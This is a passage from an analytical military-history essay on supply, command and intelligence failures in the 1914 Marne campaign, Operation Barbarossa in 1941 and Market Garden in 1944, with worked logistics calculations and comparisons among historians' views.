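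The first obstacle was the Belgian fortress of Liège. Because Moltke would not cross Dutch territory, two armies had to pass it through a corridor only twelve miles wide. *The Schlieffen War Plan* (Petersen, 2008), a thesis by a U.S. Marine logistics officer, puts their strength at nearly 600,000 men. Moltke therefore had to seize the town at once in a surprise raid. 1914-1918-Online's *Moltke, Helmuth Johannes Ludwig von* (2016) points out that this left no room for a political solution to the crisis.

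The attack on Liège began on 4 August, with units still at peacetime strength. The Germans took the town on the 7th, but the ring of twelve forts around it held out. They then brought up heavy howitzers and, from 12 August, super-heavy guns with calibres of up to 42 cm. The last two forts surrendered on the 16th, and the German First and Second Armies were ready to advance the next day. Depending on Liège was dangerous because a much longer siege could have ruined the campaign before it began, but the actual siege put the right wing little or no time behind Schlieffen's timetable.

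Moltke put more than one corps on some of the roads, which threw the supply columns into disorder from the start, and nobody ever sorted them out. John Keegan cited the same crowding to argue that a stronger right wing would not have helped. A corps on a single road stretched about 29 km, and troops could march at most 32 km in a day, so the tail had barely left camp when the head reached the next one. Keegan thought the plan needed another 200,000 men and that the roads had no room for them. If he was right, the officers' remedy of keeping the right wing strong was partly impossible.

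### Trains, trucks and horses

Much of the later writing on supply in this campaign goes back to Martin van Creveld's *The wheel that broke* (2023), the online edition of a chapter in his *Supplying War* (first published in 1977). Van Creveld warned that nobody knows how much food and ammunition the armies used at a given time and place, or how many loaded trains crossed Belgium. So precise figures for 1914 are mostly estimates.

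The best-known figure is for fodder. According to Petersen, First Army had 84,000 horses, which needed nearly two million pounds of fodder a day. This is consistent with the standard ration of 22 pounds a horse given in Weapons and Warfare, which comes to 1.85 million pounds, or about 840 metric tons. These figures are for what the horses should have had, and they certainly ate less.

Nobody had planned to bring this fodder from Germany. The army had gone from about one horse for every four men in 1870 to one for every three in 1914, but the staff had ignored the fodder problems of the earlier war. According to *No Arrangements to Feed any Horses*, the staff passed the problem down to lower-level commanders. It seems to have had little choice, because a German column of 17 trucks with trailers carried 102 tons, by the count in *Trucks*, and a single day's fodder for First Army alone would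 have filled more than eight columns. Roads to the Great War (2020) cites van Creveld's view that feeding the horses from Germany would have been impossible.

The German army's horses fed on local crops. The harvest had just come in, but much of the grain was still green and made them ill, and many died early in the campaign. By the time of the Marne, most were too weak to keep up. Horse-drawn guns fell behind, and at least one cavalry division had to leave the line because its horses were starving.

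Petersen writes that the country could not remotely support the right wing, but this overstates how hard it was to feed the soldiers. Van Creveld found that Schlieffen had been right to expect the troops to feed themselves on the way. They had some hungry days, but they were able to take food from a rich farming region in late summer.

Armies could not gather ammunition from farms, however. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* repeats van Creveld's comparison with 1870–71, when the average Prussian infantryman fired 56 rounds and the average gun 199, fewer than the army had set out with. By 1914 the army needed a constant supply of shells, which tied it to the railways. The Belgians and French had blown up bridges and tunnels as they withdrew, and German engineers could not repair the lines as fast as the infantry marched. By the Marne, all but one of the German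 armies had moved too far from its railhead, the forward point where supplies left the train.

Wagons and trucks had to cover the rest. Horse-drawn wagons normally made about twelve miles (19 km) a day, less than the infantry they were following, so the gap grew even when the roads were clear. The trucks could average 30 km an hour and kept the advance going, but there were few of them, and drivers worked around the clock without enough spare parts. Petersen estimates that nearly 60 per cent had broken down by 9 September. Van Creveld likewise describes a supply system that reached the Marne only by improvisation. He says Schlieffen had behaved "like an ostrich" about supply, and he credits Moltke, who had introduced the motor transport companies, with improving on what Schlieffen left him.

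Petersen concludes that poor logistics was the plan's strategic failure. David Stahel, a historian of the German army, also gives supply a large part in the defeat. He writes that the armies east of Paris were 100 km from the nearest railhead and ran disastrously short of ammunition. Van Creveld disagrees. He judges that enough shells got forward, that no German unit lost an engagement for lack of supplies, and that supply failures did not cause the defeat on the Marne. But he thinks that if the Germans had won there, exhaustion, hungry horses and distant railheads would have prevented much of a pursuit.

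Van Creveld's conclusion seems more likely for the battle itself, because the retreat began when staff officers decided on it, not when the guns stopped firing. Petersen and Stahel have the stronger argument about the campaign as a whole, because Moltke needed to destroy the French army, and an army that cannot pursue a beaten enemy will rarely destroy it.

### One radio in Luxembourg

Moltke directed the campaign from Koblenz and, after 30 August, from a cramped schoolhouse in Luxembourg. He commanded seven armies in the west and an eighth fighting the Russians. His orders to Kluck had to pass through several unreliable communication links.

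The delays began at supreme headquarters, which had only one radio station. Each army on the right wing had two sets, a modern Telefunken with a range of 250 to 300 km and an older Poulsen with a range of about 100 km. According to *Communications Telephone*, the two types could not communicate with each other. The Telefunken reached its full range only in ideal weather, so messages passed through relay stations. Signals from the Eiffel Tower transmitter often drowned them out, and operators had to send them again. Roads to the Great War (2024) reports delays of eight to twelve hours during the battle of the Marne, while *The Auftragstaktik Problem* reports frequent delays of up to 24 hours.

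Army headquarters could not radio orders to their corps, because the corps had no radios. Each corps had telephone detachments, which carried between 72 and 160 km of wire and had to lay it as the corps advanced. First Army had no wire to its corps until after the battle of Mons, and Second Army had none until after St Quentin at the end of August. Below the corps, messages went by rider or car. Kluck and Bülow, whose armies marched side by side, could not rely on their radios to reach each other, so they sent officers.

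The army had tested its command methods in peacetime manoeuvres, but it could always use the civilian telephone network there, so the problem of commanding at a distance never came up.

The armies were moving 20 km a day, so an order that took half a day to arrive was about 10 km out of date. On the evening of 2 September Moltke ordered First Army to follow behind Second Army and protect the flank against Paris. To obey, Kluck would have had to slow down and let Second Army get ahead. Instead, he left one reserve corps to watch Paris and took the rest of his army south-east after the French. On 4 September Moltke, who now knew that the French were moving troops to Paris, radioed an order for First and Second Armies to stop and face the city. Most headquarters received the order on the morning of the 5th, when part of Kluck's army had already reached the Marne.

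Kluck's freedom to interpret orders was mission command at a very high level, and there was another case in Lorraine. Moltke wanted Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded Sixth Army, to retreat and lure the French into a trap. On 17 August he sent a lieutenant colonel to explain this, without a written order or a map. Rupprecht replied that headquarters should either give him freedom or direct him step by step. He attacked on 20 August and drove the French back towards their own fortresses, which presumably made it easier for the French to spare troops for Paris.

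Then Rupprecht's staff reported an overwhelming success. Moltke believed it and let the armies in Lorraine continue attacking towards the fortress line, when he could have moved some of their troops north. The Sixth Army had exaggerated, and nobody from supreme headquarters had gone to check. Radio problems did not cause the mistake, since the two headquarters had discussed the situation by telephone.

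### Hentsch's mission

On 5 September the French Sixth Army, newly assembled around Paris, moved against Kluck's exposed flank. Kluck turned to meet it along the river Ourcq and pulled more and more of his troops north-west. On 7 September, according to Weapons and Warfare, he heard that the British were advancing slowly towards the gap between his army and Bülow's. Shortly before noon he nevertheless ordered two more corps north for an all-out attack on the French, betting that he could win before the British got through.

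By the 8th, Moltke had no clear idea of what was happening. He sent Richard Hentsch, a lieutenant colonel who headed the intelligence section, to tour the armies by car instead of going himself. First Army's headquarters was about 330 km away. On the way there, over roads full of supply columns, Hentsch stopped at the Fifth, Fourth, Third and Second Armies, and he drove perhaps 500 to 600 km in all. He carried no written order. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* calls his instructions ambiguous and says it is still unclear whether he had authority to order a retreat.

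Hentsch spent the night at Bülow's headquarters, where the mood was grim because of the gap. On the morning of the 9th, Second Army decided to withdraw. Around midday Hentsch reached First Army and spoke to its chief of staff, Kuhl, who thought his army was winning on the Ourcq. But Second Army's withdrawal would soon leave First Army on its own, so it retreated as well. Kuhl was one of the officers who later wrote that Schlieffen's plan could not have failed. Hentsch died during the war, so he too could not answer his critics in the 1920s.

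Hentsch may well have been right to order First Army to retreat. The British were entering the gap, and nobody can show that Kluck would have beaten the French before the British reached his rear. The more serious fault was that a lieutenant colonel had to make the decision. Moltke had no personal contact with any of his army commanders between 2 August and 11 September, and he had no army group headquarters between himself and the armies. Putting First Army under Bülow was a makeshift substitute. Kluck resented the arrangement, questioned whether it still applied, and got free of it on 1 September, a few days before the two armies most needed a common commander.

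### Joffre's visits and his trains

The French commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, had a staff about as small as Moltke's and subordinates who were just as difficult. General Lanrezac of the Fifth Army, widely considered the best of the French army commanders, had insulted the British commander at their first meeting, and on 28 August he refused an order to counter-attack. Joffre first sent a colonel to explain, as Moltke would have done. Lanrezac refused again. The next day Joffre drove about 189 km to Lanrezac's headquarters, ready to dismiss him on the spot.

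Lanrezac attacked and lost the battle, known as St Quentin or Guise, but he held up Bülow and gave Joffre time to assemble the Sixth Army near Paris. Joffre dismissed him anyway on 3 September, just before the counter-offensive. Joffre could leave his headquarters because he had a capable deputy, General Berthelot, to keep it running. Moltke had no such deputy and also had to deal with the Kaiser and the eastern front, which makes it easier to understand why he stayed at his.

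Joffre's other advantage was the railway. As the German infantry marched farther from its railheads, French troops retreated towards intact lines that fanned out from Paris. Joffre used these lines to move divisions from the quieter eastern end of his front to the west. The Allied force facing the German right wing grew from about 17½ divisions in late August to about 41 at the Marne.

The French soldiers also surprised their enemies. HistoryNet quotes a letter of 9 September in which Karl von Wenninger, Bavaria's representative at imperial headquarters, asked who would have expected the French to attack so desperately for three days after ten days of defeat and flight. The routes of the French railways were well known before the campaign, but no German staff could have been sure that French soldiers would fight like this.

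### What failed

The worst failure in execution was poor communication. Moltke could not have had better radios in August 1914, but he could have written down what Hentsch was authorised to do, moved his headquarters closer to the right wing, or driven to see Bülow and Kluck. Joffre's drive to Lanrezac shows that such visits were practical with the cars and roads of 1914. With better communication, the Germans could probably have avoided the hurried retreat of 9 September and might have held a line on the Marne.

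Coordination was a separate failure. Kluck knew by 3 September that Moltke wanted his army behind Bülow's, but he kept advancing. A commander over both armies, with the authority to halt either, could have kept them together. Moltke had enough senior generals to appoint one, so this failure too was avoidable with the means he had.

The main timing failure was the transfer of two corps to East Prussia. On 25 August, when Moltke believed he had practically won in the west, he took the Guard Reserve Corps and XI Corps from the Second and Third Armies and sent them east by rail. They were still on the trains when the Germans won at Tannenberg, so they missed the decisive battles both there and on the Marne. Supply also failed, most clearly for the horses, but this was mainly a fault in planning, since the transport units could not have delivered fodder that nobody had arranged to send. Petersen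 mentions that Groener had studied the plan's transport problems for Moltke before the war, and thinks the results probably showed that the plan had little chance. This seems inconsistent with what Groener wrote afterwards.

HistoryNet calls the Marne a close battle that small changes might have turned. That may be true, but the troop numbers for the whole campaign were much less favourable to Germany. If Moltke had kept the two corps in France and put his eight new divisions on the right wing, where the officers wanted more strength, he would have had about 28 corps between Verdun and Paris, compared with the 33½ Schlieffen had asked for. The extra troops would also have needed roads and shells, and they could not have pursued the French very far after a victory.

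So the deeper failure was one of insight, though an unusual one, because the planners had the necessary information. Schlieffen had written that his army was probably too weak for the operation. Moltke also had doubts, and said in May 1914 that the Germans were not superior to the French. Moltke's campaign was unsound as a plan to destroy the French army in six weeks, but it was workable as an invasion that might have ended with the Germans holding the Marne, and its commanders handled it badly.

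Soon after the war, the historian Hans Delbrück argued that Germany should have defended in the west and attacked Russia, as the elder Moltke had once planned. It could then have left Belgium alone, which would have given Britain less reason to fight. Former staff officers answered that an attack on Russia would have ended like Napoleon's in 1812. In any case, it was too late to choose this plan in August 1914, because in 1913 the younger Moltke had dropped the deployment plan for a major offensive in the east.

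## Supply in the German invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941

On 22 June 1941 Germany launched Operation Barbarossa, its invasion of the Soviet Union, with three million German troops, half a million allied troops, 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses. Army Group North advanced towards Leningrad, Army Group Centre towards Moscow and Army Group South into Ukraine. By mid-July Army Group Centre had reached Smolensk, about two-thirds of the way to Moscow. In early December it stopped just outside Moscow, and the Red Army drove it back.

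Hitler told his commanders in March 1941 that the invasion would be a war of extermination. Megargee, in *Rejecting Catastrophe*, finds no hint in the sources of the time that any of them resisted. The killing was partly a result of supply planning, because the army knew it could not bring up enough food and planned to take it from the population. By the spring of 1942 millions of Soviet citizens were dead. Prisoners of war also died in huge numbers.

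### One decisive battle near the border

Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, directed the planning. He and his colleagues counted on destroying the Red Army west of the Dvina and Dnieper rivers, about 500 km into an advance on Moscow. German intelligence believed that the Soviet Union had no strategic reserves to replace these forces, so the generals expected the Soviet state to collapse once they were destroyed. The German army would then only have to occupy as much territory as it wanted. The planners allowed eleven to fourteen weeks for the whole campaign, including three weeks in the middle to bring up supplies.

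An early draft of the invasion plan, written by General Erich Marcks in August 1940, shows how much German supply depended on defeating the Red Army early. The Department of the Army's *The German Campaign in Russia* (1955) summarises the draft. Marcks expected German forces to take five to seven weeks to fight through the border region and the forests beyond it. If the Red Army was beaten by then, a few armoured and motorised divisions could take Moscow and Leningrad in another week or two. If it could still offer organised resistance, the Germans would have to stop for three to six weeks to build up supplies, which would also give the Soviet Union time to raise new troops.

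Ernst Köstring, the German military attaché in Moscow, discussed the plan with Marcks and doubted that taking the capital would decide the war. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had vast industrial resources beyond the Urals.

Davie's *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* (2017) describes the final supply arrangements, which had two stages. Trucks would first supply the armies from depots on the Polish border. Meanwhile, railway engineers would restore a double-track line behind each army group, with capacity for at least 24 trains a day. Each army group would then set up a new supply base about 400 km inside Soviet territory. Army Group Centre's base would be at Minsk, and trucks would run from there to support a second battle around Smolensk.

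As in 1914, the armies would live mostly off the countryside. According to Book and Sword, they would depend on deliveries for fuel, spare parts and shells. Megargee describes the stocks of men, equipment and munitions as barely enough even for the short campaign the generals expected.

### The range of a truck

Trucks had to bridge the gap between the railhead and the front, and the amount they could deliver fell as the gap grew. A simple formula gives the daily delivery:

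daily delivery = lift capacity × share of trucks running × km driven per day ÷ (2 × distance)

Lift capacity is the load that the whole fleet can carry at once. The distance counts twice because each truck has to drive back empty. Suppose a fleet can lift 20,000 tons, 70 per cent of the trucks are running, and each covers 200 km a day:

| Distance from railhead to front | Days for a round trip | Tons delivered per day |
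|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 | 14,000 |
| 300 km | 3 | about 4,700 |
| 500 km | 5 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 km | 10 | 1,400 |

These figures are too high because the formula leaves out loading and unloading time. If that takes half a day per trip, deliveries fall to about 9,300 tons at 100 km and 2,500 at 500 km. The trucks' own fuel also takes up more of their load the further they drive.

For the invasion, the army increased the capacity of its long-distance truck fleet from 19,000 to 60,000 tons, largely by taking vehicles from civilian firms. Davie puts the needs of the 135 divisions at 32,000 tons a day and calculates that the trucks could meet them up to 300 km from the depots. By the formula, this requires every truck to run every day and cover about 300 km a day, half of it empty. If 70 per cent of the trucks ran and each covered 200 km a day, the fleet could deliver 32,000 tons a day only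 up to about 130 km from the depots. Halder noted on 10 July, less than three weeks into the campaign, that a quarter of the heavy transport was out of action.

Trucks could not have replaced the railway all the way to Moscow. Van Creveld, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, estimated that doing so would have taken at least ten times as many vehicles as the army had. The formula gives a similar answer. To deliver 32,000 tons a day over 1,000 km, the Germans would have needed trucks able to carry about 460,000 tons at once, nearly eight times their fleet's capacity.

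### Gauge, locomotives and unloading

Soviet rails were about nine centimetres further apart than German ones, so German trains could not run on them. Engineers could convert a line fairly quickly by moving the rails closer together, although popular accounts often treat the difference as the main obstacle. In 1886 railway companies in the southern United States converted 18,500 km of track in 36 hours. Halder expected one battalion to convert 20 km a day. On 8 August 1941 the head of the railway engineers reported that his men had converted 4,414 km in Army Group Centre's area, about four times the 1,070 km from the Polish border to Moscow.

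Steam locomotives caused more lasting trouble. An engine ran only between its home depot and the next one, about 80 km down the line, where another engine took over the train. The number of trains a line could carry therefore depended on each depot's locomotives, coal, water and repair shops. Retreating Soviet railwaymen wrecked the depots as well as the bridges. According to Davie, the loss of one depot put about 100 km of track out of use.

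The German engineers had orders to stay close behind the advancing armies. They changed the track gauge and patched the bridges, but left the signals, telephones and engine sheds to railway units that lacked the equipment to repair them. Without covered sheds, German locomotives broke down in the cold, and by February 1942 at least 70 per cent were out of service.

The Germans needed Soviet locomotives on lines that still had the Soviet gauge, but Soviet railwaymen had taken most of the locomotives away. The Soviets lost only about 2,000 of some 24,200. On 2 August Halder listed the shortage of Soviet rolling stock, especially locomotives, as the main reason for the poor rail service, according to the CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point*.

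Slow unloading also limited supply. A loaded train standing at a station blocks the track and keeps its wagons from making another trip. Herman Haupt, who ran the Union's military railways in the American Civil War, had set strict rules against such delays in 1862. Davie reports that Army Group Centre's transport officer did not realise until August 1941 that he could reach his target of 24 trains a day only if the trains were unloaded at their destination.

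Responsibility for the railways was badly divided. Rudolf Gercke, the armed forces' transport chief, ran the trains, while Eduard Wagner, the army's quartermaster general, supplied the troops from the railheads onward. The engineers rebuilt the lines and then handed them to newly formed operating companies. The company behind Army Group Centre started work in Brest with 60 men, no telephones and no maps of the lines. It sent locomotives out for days at a time to explore them. In September the SS murdered the company's entire printing staff in a massacre of Jews.

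The railway lines just across the border had low capacity even when undamaged. According to a CIA document (1978), lines from the Soviet interior could carry 692 pairs of trains a day towards the western border, but lines in the territory that the Soviet Union had annexed since 1939 could carry only 444. Davie puts the main line to Minsk at only 30 trains a day, although Soviet planners had counted on 72.

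Early in 1942, American intelligence analysts calculated from the number of usable tracks that 275 supply trains a day could have reached the main German bases. Halder's diary, which the CIA later compared with their report, gives a figure of 59 for early September 1941. The analysts had noted that skilled railway staff might be a problem, but did not pursue it. In December 1941 Halder complained that he had ten railwaymen per kilometre of line when he needed sixteen, and that only one of the ten was German.

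### Trains for Army Group Centre

The target of 24 trains a day for each army group came to about 10,800 tons. It covered fuel, ammunition and some food and fodder, but no replacement men, horses or equipment. Later in the war an army group needed about 75 trains a day for normal operations.

The figures for mid-July and mid-August come from a chapter by the American historian R. H. S. Stolfi, quoted at length in a forum thread, *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*. The September and late November figures come from Halder's diary, as reported in the CIA's comparison, and the early November figures come from Stahel.

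| 1941 | Trains arriving per day | Trains needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | 14 | 24 (planned) |
| Mid-August | about 24 | 24 (planned) |
| Early September | 29 | 24 (planned), plus stocks for the next offensive |
| Early November | 16 | 32 (minimum) |
| Late November | 31, of which 6 or 7 stopped short of the forward bases | 32 (minimum) |

Megargee warns that Halder edited his diary heavily after the war. But Halder had little reason to alter routine train counts, so they are probably more reliable than his opinions.

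In mid-July the railway limited supply more than the trucks did. Fourteen trains brought about 6,300 tons a day to the area around Minsk, and Army Group Centre's working trucks could carry 30,700 tons at a time. If each truck covered 200 km a day, they could move all the supplies arriving by rail up to 490 km. Moscow was about 700 km from Minsk.

By late August trains were arriving at Smolensk, about 400 km from Moscow by road. The same trucks could have carried about 7,700 tons a day over that distance, so they could no longer have kept up with 24 trains. The shortage of trucks therefore mattered more as the rail service improved, and the fleet was shrinking. On 18 November Halder recorded that 30 per cent of the army's cars and trucks were gone and another 55 per cent needed repair.

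In the south, barely a quarter of the scheduled trains reached the two easternmost railheads in October, according to Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR’s railway system*. Monthly ammunition deliveries for the whole front fell from almost 119,000 tons in August to 68,000 in November, according to figures that one contributor to the forum thread cites from the multi-volume history *Germany and the Second World War*. The army also had to choose what to load, so for the autumn offensive it sent fuel and ammunition forward and left the winter clothing in depots in Poland.

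### What the staff knew

In October 1940 the army's operations staff, under Friedrich Paulus, finished a survey of the coming campaign. Paulus's officers expected to have 145 German divisions against about 170 Soviet ones, and they found no fully satisfactory answer to several of the campaign's problems. Paulus also ran war games of the plan in late November and early December. According to *The Crucial Role of the Operational Artist* (Ruppelt, 2017), the games revealed critical problems with distance, supply, maintenance, time and the ratio of forces. Halder neither changed the plan nor confronted Hitler with the results. He also left the plan unchanged after later exercises again showed that the supply lines would be too long.

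Wagner's quartermaster staff also warned of supply limits. According to a contributor to *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, pre-war calculations showed that the army could supply an advance of about 300 miles (480 km) for 20 days. Deliveries would then fall to 10 to 20 per cent of what the troops needed, and the advance would have to stop.

The planners heeded the warning by including three weeks for such a stop in their timetable. But they wrongly assumed that the Red Army would be defeated by then, so that the pause would do little harm.

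Secrecy made the railway planning worse. Experts in Germany knew a good deal about Soviet railways from trade journals, and German firms had built hundreds of Soviet locomotives in the 1920s. But when army planners asked the liaison officer of the Reichsbahn, the German state railway, for information in 1940, he had none because nobody had told the Reichsbahn that the Soviet Union was a target.

Success on the battlefield made the supply officers optimistic too. On 5 October, soon after the start of the offensive against Moscow, Wagner wrote that the last great collapse was at hand and marvelled at Hitler's military judgement. On 24 October, with the army stuck in the mud, he wrote that the war could not end that year.

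On 13 November Halder met the chiefs of staff of the army groups and armies at Orsha, west of Smolensk. He wanted them to advance at least 250 km beyond Moscow before winter. They objected, and the officers from the northern and southern groups wanted to stop at once. Otto Eckstein, Army Group Centre's chief supply officer, explained how precarious his supply position was. Halder clapped him on the back and said that Eckstein's calculations gave him good reason to worry, but that war also took a little luck and they did not want to hold back the army group's commander, Fedor von Bock, if Bock thought he could do it.

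### Kiev, the mud and Moscow

After the war, German generals told a receptive American audience that Hitler alone was to blame for the defeat. Their main evidence was his decision in August 1941 to put Leningrad and Ukraine ahead of Moscow, which Halder and most of the other generals wanted to attack first. On 25 August part of Army Group Centre turned south, and within a month the Germans had encircled Kiev and captured over 600,000 men. Halder called this battle the greatest strategic blunder of the eastern campaign. The attack on Moscow did not begin until October. The Germans again took huge numbers of prisoners, but then the autumn rains turned the roads to mud.

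When the army invaded, Hitler and Halder had not agreed on a main effort for the second half of the campaign, so it is hard to maintain that Hitler abandoned an agreed plan. His directive of December 1940 gave Leningrad priority and left Moscow for later. Ruppelt shows that Halder nevertheless went on planning around Moscow, because he expected events to prove him right once the campaign had started. The lack of agreement was a fault in the strategic design, and Halder shared responsibility for it.

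Mud kept supplies from getting through in October, and the frost that finally hardened the roads also damaged trucks and locomotives. But the mud comes every autumn, and the German staff, who planned to finish the campaign in eleven to fourteen weeks, had decided not to prepare for it properly. Stahel (2015), in *The idle Typhoon*, describes Army Group Centre at the start of November as spread along an 800 km front. Roads and conditions had delayed the Second Army, on its southern wing, more than the enemy had.

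Stolfi makes the most detailed argument that Germany could have won. In *German Casualties and Tank Losses*, he argues that Army Group Centre was still strong enough to set out for Moscow on 13 August. The Germans had lost 179,500 men by 2 August, and he puts their losses by the end of the month at about 257,000, fewer than the 275,000 they had expected and had replacements ready for. He estimates that the army group would have had 1,157 of its original 1,780 tanks running in mid-August and another 356 under repair. He thinks that 24 trains a day and railheads at Orsha and Smolensk could have supplied an advance by the entire army group.

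The tank figures are somewhat optimistic. Guderian and Hermann Hoth, who commanded the army group's two armoured groups, put their strength for an attack on Moscow at 50 and 60 per cent. Stolfi's figure of 65 per cent assumes that they would have repaired more tanks if they had known about the attack earlier.

Stolfi's case on supply is weaker. On 15 July Wagner's office judged that it could supply an advance on Moscow by 17 divisions, about a third of the army group, while the rest stayed where they were. Stolfi argues that a month later it could have supplied an advance by the whole army group, because ten more trains were arriving each day. But 24 trains a day only met the planned daily needs and left little to stockpile for an offensive. He also says that the engineers had converted the line as far as Smolensk before the end of July. The army group's maps, which Davie consulted, show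 trains unloading at Orsha, more than 100 km short of Smolensk, on 31 July, and at Smolensk only on 28 August.

Another contributor to the forum thread objects that Stolfi says nothing about the supply situation on the Soviet side. The same objection largely applies to Soviet manpower. An advance on Moscow in August would have left the Soviet armies around Kiev, with more than 600,000 men, on the German southern flank. The Soviet Union was also raising new divisions faster than it lost old ones.

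A force of 17 divisions might still have reached Moscow in September, and perhaps taken it. Losing the city would have hurt the Soviet Union badly, because so many of its railways met there. But the Soviet government might have fought on, as Tsar Alexander I did after losing Moscow in 1812.

Several historians blame the failure more on the campaign's design than on anything that happened in August. Van Creveld calls the basic orders rambling and confused, and stresses that each army group had a single railway line and far too few trucks. Stahel's *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East* (2009) argues that the campaign had already failed by late summer, before the mud and the frost. Megargee thinks the plan's most important flaw was the assumption that the Soviet state would collapse after its first defeats.

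### Supply and Soviet mobilisation

On 3 July Halder wrote that the Germans had probably won the campaign within fourteen days. His reasoning was sound given German estimates of the Red Army, since Army Group Centre alone had killed or captured more than 400,000 men, but those estimates were badly wrong. The Germans believed that the Red Army had 2 million men, when it had over 5 million, and they overestimated how many of its units were near the border, where they could be trapped. By 1 July the Soviet Union had called up another 5.3 million men. By 1 August it had formed 144 new divisions and had 401 in all, even after losing 46.

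Halder recognised the mistake on 11 August. He had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had now counted 360. He wrote that they were poorly equipped and often badly led, but "if we smash a dozen of them, the Russians simply put up another dozen."

The supply failure and the failure of insight happened together, so their effects are easier to separate by imagining the campaign without each in turn. Suppose first that the Germans had run their supply as well as their means allowed. They could have let experienced railwaymen run the lines from the start, unloaded trains promptly and repaired depots before extending the track. Later rail traffic provides some evidence of how much this could have achieved. In the last four weeks of 1941, an average of 47.5 pairs of trains a day crossed the border into the occupied east. The transport ministry took over the railways early in 1942, and the average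 for that year was 108. Much of the improvement came from a large construction programme, though, so only part of it would have been possible in 1941.

With better-run railways, Army Group Centre might have received its 24 trains a day in July, and could have attacked Moscow some weeks earlier or with more divisions. It would still have faced the new Soviet armies. In November its troops would have been better fed and clothed, but it would have had no additional men to replace its losses.

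If supply had gone exactly as it did, but the Red Army had been as small and as hard to replace as the planners believed, little would have stood between Smolensk and Moscow by mid-July. Marcks had thought that a few motorised divisions could occupy the city against a beaten enemy, so Wagner's 17 divisions would have been more than enough. The supply system could probably have sustained a pursuit, though not another major battle.

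The failure of insight was therefore decisive, and it caused most of the supply failure. The Germans underestimated Soviet reserves, so they planned for a short war and lacked the trucks and trains for the years of fighting that followed. They also failed in execution by neglecting depots and not unloading trains, but those failures delayed them by only weeks.

Intelligence was hard to gather in Stalin's police state, so the planners could not have known the exact number of Soviet reserves, but they could have known how uncertain their estimate was. Köstring, the German military attaché in Moscow, had told them about the industry beyond the Urals, and the Red Army had won its war with Finland after early defeats. The historian Geoffrey Megargee sees racism as the only apparent explanation for why officers who served one dictatorship assumed that another would collapse at the first blow.

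Barbarossa was thus an unsound plan, which its commanders carried out with great tactical skill but poor logistics. It was not a reasonable gamble either, because Germany was still at war with Britain and the planners had no reserve of men or equipment in case the Soviet Union kept fighting. When the Red Army counter-attacked in December, some German commanders wanted to withdraw. Hitler allowed only a few local retreats, partly because the army no longer had the fuel, vehicles and horses to pull its heavy weapons back.

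## Operation Market Garden, 1944

By early September 1944 the German army in the west appeared to be collapsing. The Allies had broken out of Normandy, and the British reached Brussels on 3 September and Antwerp the next day. But most Allied supplies still came through the Normandy beaches, hundreds of miles back, and the Rhine still protected the German heartland. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the northern group of armies, proposed crossing the Rhine in the Netherlands before the Germans recovered. Airborne troops would seize a series of bridges, and a column of tanks would drive over them. The supreme commander, General Dwight Eisenhower, approved the plan on 10 September. HistoryNet quotes him as later saying that he had "insisted upon it."

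The operation began on 17 September. Nine days later the survivors of the British 1st Airborne Division escaped by night across the Lower Rhine at Arnhem, and the Allies abandoned the operation.

### The plan

According to the chapter *Operation MARKET-GARDEN* in the US Army's official history, the Allies' main objectives were to cross the Rhine and capture the Ruhr, Germany's largest industrial region. A northern route would also take them around the end of the West Wall, the fortified line along the German border.

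Market, the airborne half of the operation, used three and a half divisions. The American 101st Airborne Division was to take the bridges between Eindhoven and Veghel. The American 82nd was to take the bridges over the Maas at Grave and the Waal at Nijmegen, and the high ground nearby. The British 1st Airborne Division was to take the bridge over the Lower Rhine at Arnhem, with a Polish brigade joining it on the third day. In Garden, the ground half, XXX Corps under Lieutenant General Brian Horrocks was to drive 99 miles north from a bridgehead thirteen miles south of Eindhoven to the IJsselmeer, a large lake. Nijmegen was 53 miles from the start line and Arnhem 62, according to the National Army Museum. Horrocks expected to be in Arnhem before the end of 20 September and at the lake within six days.

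The planners had seven days to prepare, whereas earlier airborne operations had usually taken weeks or months. They could reuse some of their work on Comet, a smaller version that Montgomery's headquarters had just cancelled. Montgomery first said that he lacked the supplies to start before 23 September. When Eisenhower promised him a thousand tons a day by air and truck, Montgomery moved the date up to the 17th, because every day of delay gave the Germans more time to organise. Eisenhower's headquarters, SHAEF, was also eager to use its airborne troops, which the official history compares to "coins burning holes in SHAEF's pocket." It had considered eighteen plans for them that summer, but the ground forces had usually been about to overrun the objectives before the troops could jump.

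The Allies had enough transport aircraft to carry only about half the troops at once. The division commanders asked for more than one flight on the first day, so that their men would arrive before the Germans could react. The transport commanders said the crews needed rest and the aircraft needed maintenance and repairs. General Lewis Brereton, who commanded the airborne army, agreed with them and allowed one flight a day. Bringing in the divisions would therefore take up to four days, and the flying weather had to be good on every one of them. The corps commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Browning, brought his own headquarters in the first flight. Reynolds, a retired British major general, says this used up 38 gliders that the division at Arnhem badly needed.

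The British division wanted to land close to the Arnhem bridge, on both sides of it. The planners chose landing zones only on the north side, six to eight miles from the bridge, because they were worried about anti-aircraft guns near the city and thought the ground south of the river was too boggy and too cut up by dikes. According to The New York Review of Books, they also dropped proposals to land troops beside the bridges at Nijmegen and Arnhem, as the British had done at the Caen Canal in Normandy, because the air chiefs feared the guns.

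### Twenty thousand vehicles on one road

Only one main road ran north through Eindhoven, Nijmegen and Arnhem. Soft ground, ditches and dikes would keep vehicles on it almost all the way. Horrocks told his officers that he intended to send 20,000 vehicles up this road in sixty hours. They would drive two abreast, and he banned all southbound traffic. His figures give the following rate:

20,000 vehicles ÷ 60 hours ≈ 333 vehicles per hour

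333 vehicles ÷ 2 lanes ≈ 167 vehicles per hour in each lane

3,600 seconds ÷ 167 vehicles ≈ one vehicle every 22 seconds in each lane

This is not especially difficult on a clear road. At a steady ten miles an hour, the vehicles in each lane would be nearly 100 metres apart. But the calculation allows no time for stops. Each hour's halt would hold up 333 vehicles, and wherever a wreck or a narrow bridge closed one lane, the other would have to take a vehicle every 11 seconds. There was no second road for a detour. Project '44's *Monty's Gamble* counts another 2,000 vehicles to support the airborne troops, which would take six more hours at the same rate, and also mentions bottlenecks behind the start line.

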